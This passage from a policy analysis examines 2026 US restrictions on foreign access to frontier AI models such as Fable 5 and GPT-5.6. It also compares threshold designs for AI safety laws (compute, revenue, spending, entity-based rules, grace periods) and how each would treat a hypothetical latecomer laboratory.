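OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, also reached the public late. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released it only to a small group of partners (20, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Stack) and shared their names with officials. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default". The Commerce Department approved a wider release after more government tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday*. The model went on general release on 9 July, shortly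 after partners in more countries had joined the preview.

OpenAI had received a request rather than an order like Anthropic's, but the difference may be small in practice. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary system in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release and agree on "trusted partners" for early access. Kessler told the House hearing that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow it.

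The direct harm to foreign customers was modest. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when they lost access to it, and Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. A bank in Mumbai, for example, had to use Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 for less than three weeks.

A future order could last longer. Americans also lost access to Fable 5, so Washington and Anthropic had a strong reason to settle quickly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider controls that check users' nationality. Once providers have such checks, the government could cut off only foreigners, and few American voters or companies would notice.

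### What India did

While India's government planned for greater independence, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at its IT ministry, sought assurances from Washington against "abrupt AI technology cutoffs". OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026) collects news reports from 25 and 26 June, when Indian users still could not access Fable 5. Nothing public suggests that the US assurance is binding.

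The Indian government asked its policy think tank, Niti Aayog, to find the gaps in the country's AI strategy. Kumar reports that Niti Aayog's recommendations will lead either to a larger IndiaAI Mission or to a new programme. The mission already had more than 38,000 graphics chips, over twice its earlier target, and its next phase would add data centres so that processing stays in India. Those data centres could run any model India has or can download, but they can't replace a model it has lost access to, and India's own models are far smaller than the leading ones.

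India's IT companies sell services built on American models. Tata Consultancy Services, the largest, had announced a partnership with Anthropic barely a day before the order, with plans to give Claude to 50,000 of its employees. Business Today (2026) expected no immediate damage to such partnerships but reported new doubts about depending on foreign platforms. HFS Research's *Anthropic pulling the plug will push Indian IT firms* (2026) argues that the companies will need open-source alternatives and systems that can switch between models. These would be an inexpensive safeguard for any task the second-best model can do.

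### Who gets the strongest models

Anthropic was restricting access to its strongest model before the government intervened. In April it gave Mythos Preview, an earlier model unusually good at finding security flaws, to about 50 partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, and in early June it added about 150 more. According to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, fewer than ten were Indian, including both government bodies and businesses, and they gained access after the IT ministry and the software industry's trade body lobbied for it.

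Free Press Journal names 14 countries in the Glasswing expansion. India is the only developing one, and none is in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia. The programme looks for organisations where an attack could endanger more than 100 million people, so a small country's power company would find it hard to qualify. Outsiders still benefit when partners fix flaws in widely used software, and the partners have found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But they are unlikely to check less widely used software, such as the code behind Kenya's tax system.

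Access is now wider. Anyone who can buy from Anthropic can use Fable 5.2, the current safeguarded model. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November, Anthropic invites organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2. According to Claw Times, OpenAI has a similar arrangement, with three levels of access for security work.

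| Model and period | Who could use it | Who decided | Route for foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from April 2026 | About 50 partners, later about 200 | Anthropic | Selection for Project Glasswing |
| Fable 5, 12–30 June | Nobody, in practice | Commerce Department | An individual licence |
| Mythos 5, 26–30 June | Approved entities and their staff | Commerce Department | Working for an approved entity or for Anthropic |
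| GPT-5.6, 26 June–9 July | About 20 partners at first | OpenAI, at the government's request | A few more places shortly before launch |
| Fable 5.2, now | Paying customers | Anthropic | The same as for Americans, wherever Anthropic sells |
| Mythos 5.2, now | Vetted cybersecurity and biomedical organisations | Anthropic | An application, with no public figures on how many succeed |

Price probably excludes more people than vetting does. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A hospital that used a billion input tokens and 200 million output tokens a month would pay $16,000 a month, which is a lot for a hospital in Nairobi. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) finds that African developers choose models for the practical reasons of affordability, access and agency.

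### Open-weight models as a fallback

A country that loses access to the best closed models can download an open-weight one. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and in late 2026 they are some months behind the leading American models. Once a hospital has a copy on its own servers, no government can switch it off. ORF Middle East, a research institute, considers Chinese open-weight models good enough for most business work, at a fraction of the price of American models.

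If the lag stays short, it limits the harm. With a six-month lag, a country permanently barred from American models would be using models about as good as those the leaders had half a year earlier, and most businesses could manage with those.

The lag is an average, though, and varies by task. Kimi K2.7 was not behind on the exploit in the Amazon report. But Anthropic rated Mythos 5 above every other model, and above all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting flaws in general. A defender who is six months behind may be too late if attackers have the newer model. The policy writer Anton Leicht, who has co-written a report on exporting American AI to allies, also warns that advanced AI resembles earlier digital products only superficially.

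Open release could also end. Chinese companies are not obliged to publish their next models and may prefer to charge for them. The Chinese government could restrict the release of models with dangerous hacking capabilities for the same reasons that the US government did. The US chip rule of January 2026 might also prevent Chinese developers from publishing models trained on the chips it covers. Existing copies would keep working, but a country that was six months behind when releases stopped would be two and a half years behind after two years.

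A large open-weight model also needs many chips to run. An Indonesian company can now buy those chips only if its supplier gets an American licence, although it could rent them from an American cloud company nearby.

### When refusal would matter most

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, an essay by Winter-Levy (2026) and two Carnegie Endowment colleagues, describes four scenarios based on how fast the frontier advances and on the "frontier premium", meaning how large a gap separates the leading models from cheaper substitutes, such as open-source ones. The scenarios are Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

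Refusal would do the most damage in Chokepoint World, which combines fast progress with a large gap. One company or a small group builds systems that others can't easily copy. Large amounts of compute greatly improve models, the leading laboratories find ways to block distillation, and the United States keeps its advantage in chips, partly through export controls. The US government then has the means and motive to ration the best models, and Winter-Levy sees the events of June as the beginning of such rationing.

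The same two variables affect how much a country would lose if it were refused access. If the gap is small, it can switch to a free substitute and lose little, whether progress is fast or slow. If the gap is large, it loses more, and it has time to bargain only if progress is slow. If models came to improve as much in a month as they now do in a year, a country suspended for 18 days would miss about seven months of progress at today's pace.

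*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) treats the structure of the AI market as unsettled. In one of its scenarios, training becomes so cheap that AI models are like generic drugs, and no one can control access to them. In another, models are interchangeable but only companies the size of Exxon can afford to make them. In that case, a country refused by one supplier could turn to another, unless the same government controlled them all.

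American chip controls could widen the gap. Anthropic, which favours tighter controls, expects Chinese companies to catch up with the frontier if the loopholes that give them access to computing power stay open. If closing those loopholes slows Chinese developers, India and Kenya will have weaker open-weight models to fall back on, even though neither country is the target.

Winter-Levy advises middle powers to look for leverage in the AI supply chain, which would be useful in almost any future. Chatham House suggests trading specialised capabilities to AI companies for guaranteed long-term access to models. Such a contract would not have helped in June, because the US government overruled Anthropic, which wanted to keep serving its foreign customers. A country would need leverage over the US government as well as the company.

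### How far thresholds are responsible

None of these restrictions depended on a compute threshold, so by the standard set out earlier, none counts against thresholds. Lutnick named two models, and the government's stated concern was who might use them. Anthropic and OpenAI sort customers by the work those customers do and how much the companies trust them. The critics are right that a country with no large models of its own can be constrained, but repealing every threshold law would not have kept Fable 5 online in India.

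A threshold rule would have restricted foreigners less than the June order did. The abandoned 2025 control applied to the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Mayer Brown points out that the June order also treated use over the internet as an export. Under the 2025 rule, Anthropic might have needed a licence to put Fable 5's weights in an Indian data centre, but Indian customers could have kept sending prompts to servers in the United States.

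Compute could still become part of the rules later. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS has worked out which technical parameters make a model worrying, it could publish them as a control on every developer. Training compute would be one of the easiest parameters to include. A compute threshold could then determine which models foreigners may use, even in countries that had never trained a model near it. Those countries might still prefer a published threshold to another private letter, because a company in Bengaluru could check whether a model was at risk of restriction before building a product on it.

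## Threshold designs that would spare latecomers

Several threshold designs would exempt a typical latecomer from frontier duties, but they would also exempt models that regulators may by then consider dangerous. None of them would help the latecomer buy chips, rent computing power or use a foreign model.

A hypothetical case shows how the designs differ. In 2029, a state-backed laboratory trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The laboratory has $50 million in annual revenue, and its government pays the rest of its costs. By then the world's largest training run has reached 10^28 FLOP, which is 20 times the largest known today and about 333 times the laboratory's.

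| Design | Rule | Does it cover the laboratory? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, lower | More than 10^25 FLOP | Yes, by a factor of three |
| Fixed threshold, higher | More than 10^26 FLOP | No |
| Relative threshold | At least a tenth of the largest run, so 10^27 FLOP in 2029 | No |
| Revenue test | More than $500 million a year, including affiliates | No, unless other state-owned companies count as affiliates |
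| Company-based rule | More than $1 billion a year spent on AI research and development | No, unless the government pays for that much |
| Capability test after a compute filter | Tests above 10^25 FLOP, with further duties depending on the results | It must run the tests |
| Grace period | Ten years' delay for developing countries | Not until the delay ends, if its country qualifies |

The 10^25 FLOP threshold could spread beyond Europe. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), a draft bill circulating in Congress would treat models above it as frontier systems. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, says Anthropic wrote the bill and that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks said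 on 30 November that leading models were at about 100 times that level.

### Thresholds that follow the frontier

Kumar and Manning give an example of a relative threshold. At the start of each three-month period, a regulator would identify the largest existing model. Extra duties would then apply to any model trained during that period with at least a tenth as much compute. They forecast that this rule would cover roughly the same number of new models each year. Heim and Koessler describe a similar threshold but would let regulators adjust it as they learn which models are risky.

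The laboratory would have to increase its training compute 33-fold to reach the 2029 threshold. But a relative threshold can also rise above the compute used to train models that regulators know to be dangerous. Suppose that testers find today that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The largest known run is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is 5 × 10^25 and the rule covers the model. In 2029, another developer could train an equally or more dangerous model with the same compute and release it without any tests. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the case for a relative threshold depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier.

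One unusually large run could also exempt the other leading companies. If a single company trained a model with 10^29 FLOP, the threshold would jump to 10^28, more than most of its rivals' models used. Basing the threshold on the third-largest run would prevent this, but the regulator would still need reliable figures for runs that companies prefer to keep secret.

A rule can define the frontier by capabilities instead of compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that perform no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. If the leaders' compute grew fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, the laboratory's 333-fold disadvantage would leave it about 2.3 years behind, outside the definition. An efficient developer like DeepSeek might meet the definition despite using little compute.

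*AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) recommends that Congress have a federal AI standards body define frontier AI by dangerous capabilities and update the definition regularly. This approach would leave developers less certain of their duties before training begins.

### Revenue and spending tests

Illinois has enacted SB 315, which matches California's combination of a 10^26 compute threshold and a $500 million revenue threshold, according to the Center for Data Innovation. California legislators raised the revenue threshold in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million to answer opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly analysis. The 2029 laboratory would fall below the compute threshold and even the original revenue threshold.

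Revenue is a poor measure of what a state laboratory can afford. Suppose a laboratory with $50 million in revenue of its own receives $2 billion from the government and trains a model with 10^27 FLOP. California would require only a short report on each new model and prompt reports of serious incidents. A private company with the same model and $600 million in revenue would have to publish a full safety framework.

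The law might still cover the laboratory, for two reasons. The text of SB 53 published by AGORA doesn't define "gross revenues", so the government's money might count. It also counts organisations "under common control" as affiliates. If the same government owns a national oil company, a regulator could argue that the oil company's revenue counts too.

The revenue test also does not exempt Aramco, LG and SK Telecom, which earn far more than $500 million, mostly from products other than AI models. A start-up such as Upstage would probably be exempt. California could still change which companies are covered. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape the state's approach for years.

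A spending test would count government money. New York's original limit was $100 million in total computing costs for frontier models, according to JD Supra. Because computing gets cheaper, a fixed spending limit allows more compute over time. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million would have bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024. If the price trend they cite continued, it would buy about 7 × 10^26 FLOP in 2029, and the laboratory's run would cost about $4 million.

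That increase is slower than the growth of the largest training runs, so latecomers would still approach the limit over time. It also has the same weakness as a relative threshold, because a developer could train an equally dangerous model for less money each year.

### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large AI developers as companies. Their sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development for broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. A legislature could count spending on computing alone, or combine a spending test with a compute threshold.

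Once a company was covered, the regulator could oversee all its risky activities, including some that have little to do with the size of any one model. For example, a foreign government might steal an unpublished training method, an employee might sabotage safety systems, or a company might run hundreds of small models together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, whose products change quickly and whose safety depends on how they are run from day to day. Drug regulators, by contrast, can approve products one at a time because drug development changes slowly.

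This approach also avoids having to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. A company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it had found, and report major decisions in between.

A threshold based on AI spending has advantages for latecomers over one based on revenue. It would exempt an oil company with one modest model but cover a state laboratory with a billion-dollar AI budget. Companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier.

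Ball and Ramakrishnan are more concerned that the rule would miss dangerous models built by smaller developers. If models well behind the frontier could help many people build biological weapons, company-based regulation would not be enough, and they admit they have no "very good answer". A second company-based rule might cover these developers if there were only a few. Otherwise, governments might consider restricting who could possess or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international coordination. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about protecting critical infrastructure against attacks that use AI.

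### Capability tests after a compute filter

The EU partly follows Heim and Koessler's approach, in which compute determines which models need testing and the results determine which precautions they need.

Whether the laboratory is exempt depends on what the tests measure. If they compare its model with the most advanced ones, as the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities does, a developer using 333 times less compute should usually be exempt. If they measure whether the model can help someone make a pathogen, the laboratory could fail however far behind it is.

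Either way, the laboratory has to pay for the tests. If outside testing cost $1 million, as in the earlier example, the laboratory would spend 2% of its annual revenue on it. Raising the filter to 10^26 FLOP would spare the laboratory this expense, but then nobody would have to find out whether its model was dangerous.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object to making regulation depend on dangerous capabilities, because this would give developers a reason not to look for them. A compute filter reduces this problem, since every developer above it has to test its models. A latecomer below the filter may still avoid voluntary testing, because the results could bring new duties.

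### A grace period for developing countries

Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, let a developing country delay compliance by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person a year. Industrial countries had to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known of these chemicals, by 1996, while developing countries had until 2010. Richer countries paid into a fund that helped with the costs of switching to substitutes.

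None of the threshold laws has a similar provision. The EU allows extra time for older models based on their release date, not their developer's country. A ten-year delay from August 2025 would exempt the 2029 laboratory until 2035 if its country qualified.

Using the Montreal Protocol's list of developing countries would produce odd results. The list includes China, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates but not Switzerland or France, so ByteDance would get ten more years to comply and the Swiss universities that built Apertus would get none. A list based on AI computing per person would fit better, although governments would have to agree on how to measure it.

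A grace period also gives companies a reason to relocate. If the exemption depended on where a model was trained, a leading American company could rent a data centre in an exempt country, train its model there and send the weights home within hours. The exemption could instead depend on where a developer's ultimate parent is headquartered, as it does under American chip rules. That would stop a company from qualifying through a foreign subsidiary, but its engineers and investors could still found a new company abroad. The ozone treaty had a related problem in the 1990s, when smugglers brought CFCs into the United States from countries that could still make them.

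The analogy is weakest on how the harm arises. Ozone damage depends on the total quantity of chemicals released, so a country that uses little does little harm, but a single dangerous model could cause a catastrophe even if its country had hardly any other AI computing.

The treaty's fund may be more useful to copy than its delay. A shared fund could pay for testing and security at laboratories that cannot easily afford them. The 2029 laboratory would then have the same duties as a richer developer, including testing its model, but would have help paying for them.

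### The choice between exempting latecomers and covering capabilities

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls useful thresholds "pragmatic compromises" between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure. Even with better measurement, sparing latecomers would conflict with covering every model that has a given capability.

Suppose a regulator decided in 2026 to test every model at least as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP. If efficiency tripled each year, the regulator would have to lower its threshold to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP by 2029 to keep covering those models, and could not also exempt the laboratory, which would require a threshold above 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Even at the slowest rate of improvement cited earlier, 1.57-fold a year, the threshold would have to fall to 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the laboratory's run.

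The conflict arises only if the laboratory has access to the improved methods. If the leaders keep those methods secret, the laboratory's model may be much less capable than its compute suggests. Once good methods have spread, however, a regulator cannot infer a model's capabilities from its developer's revenue or nationality, so an exemption based on either leaves some capable models untested.

That may be acceptable to a regulator watching for new abilities at the frontier. But a regulator worried about a known ability cannot exempt latecomers as a group, and can only make their duties cheaper to meet or exempt individual models that pass a test.

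### What would improve access to chips and models

None of the designs in the table changes access controls. If the laboratory trained its model as efficiently as the team that built Apertus, the run would take about 27 million chip-hours, or 12,400 H100s for 90 days. If the laboratory were in Indonesia and today's American chip rule still applied, its supplier would need a licence for those chips whether or not an AI safety law covered the model.

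The American government could address this directly with a licence guarantee, promising to approve a set number of chips for buyers that passed ownership and security checks, and to decide within a fixed time. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had a similar allowance for small orders. With one year's allowance, about 1,700 H100s, the laboratory would need about 22 months to finish its run. A guarantee would have to be several times larger to support a model of this size.

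Promises of chips can also come with conditions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that access could depend on joining a frontier regulation scheme. A latecomer that wanted to catch up might then have to accept the scheme's duties before its models reached the threshold, so an exemption below the threshold would be worth little to it. It might still join gladly if membership guaranteed the chips.

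Shared computing would let latecomers train models without importing chips. California's SB 53 set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing. An international version could reserve time for laboratories from several countries. A machine as powerful as Switzerland's Alps supercomputer could complete the 2029 laboratory's run in about three and a half months if it ran without interruption and no one else used it. The members would have to agree on who went first and whether the host government could cut off a foreign user halfway through a run.

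A country with chips or shared computing could still lose access to finished models, as India did in June. To guard against that, it would need a commitment from the government that controls the exports. A guaranteed notice period would give hospitals and banks time to move to another model. But even a treaty would probably contain an exception for national security, so downloaded open-weight models would still be more dependable.
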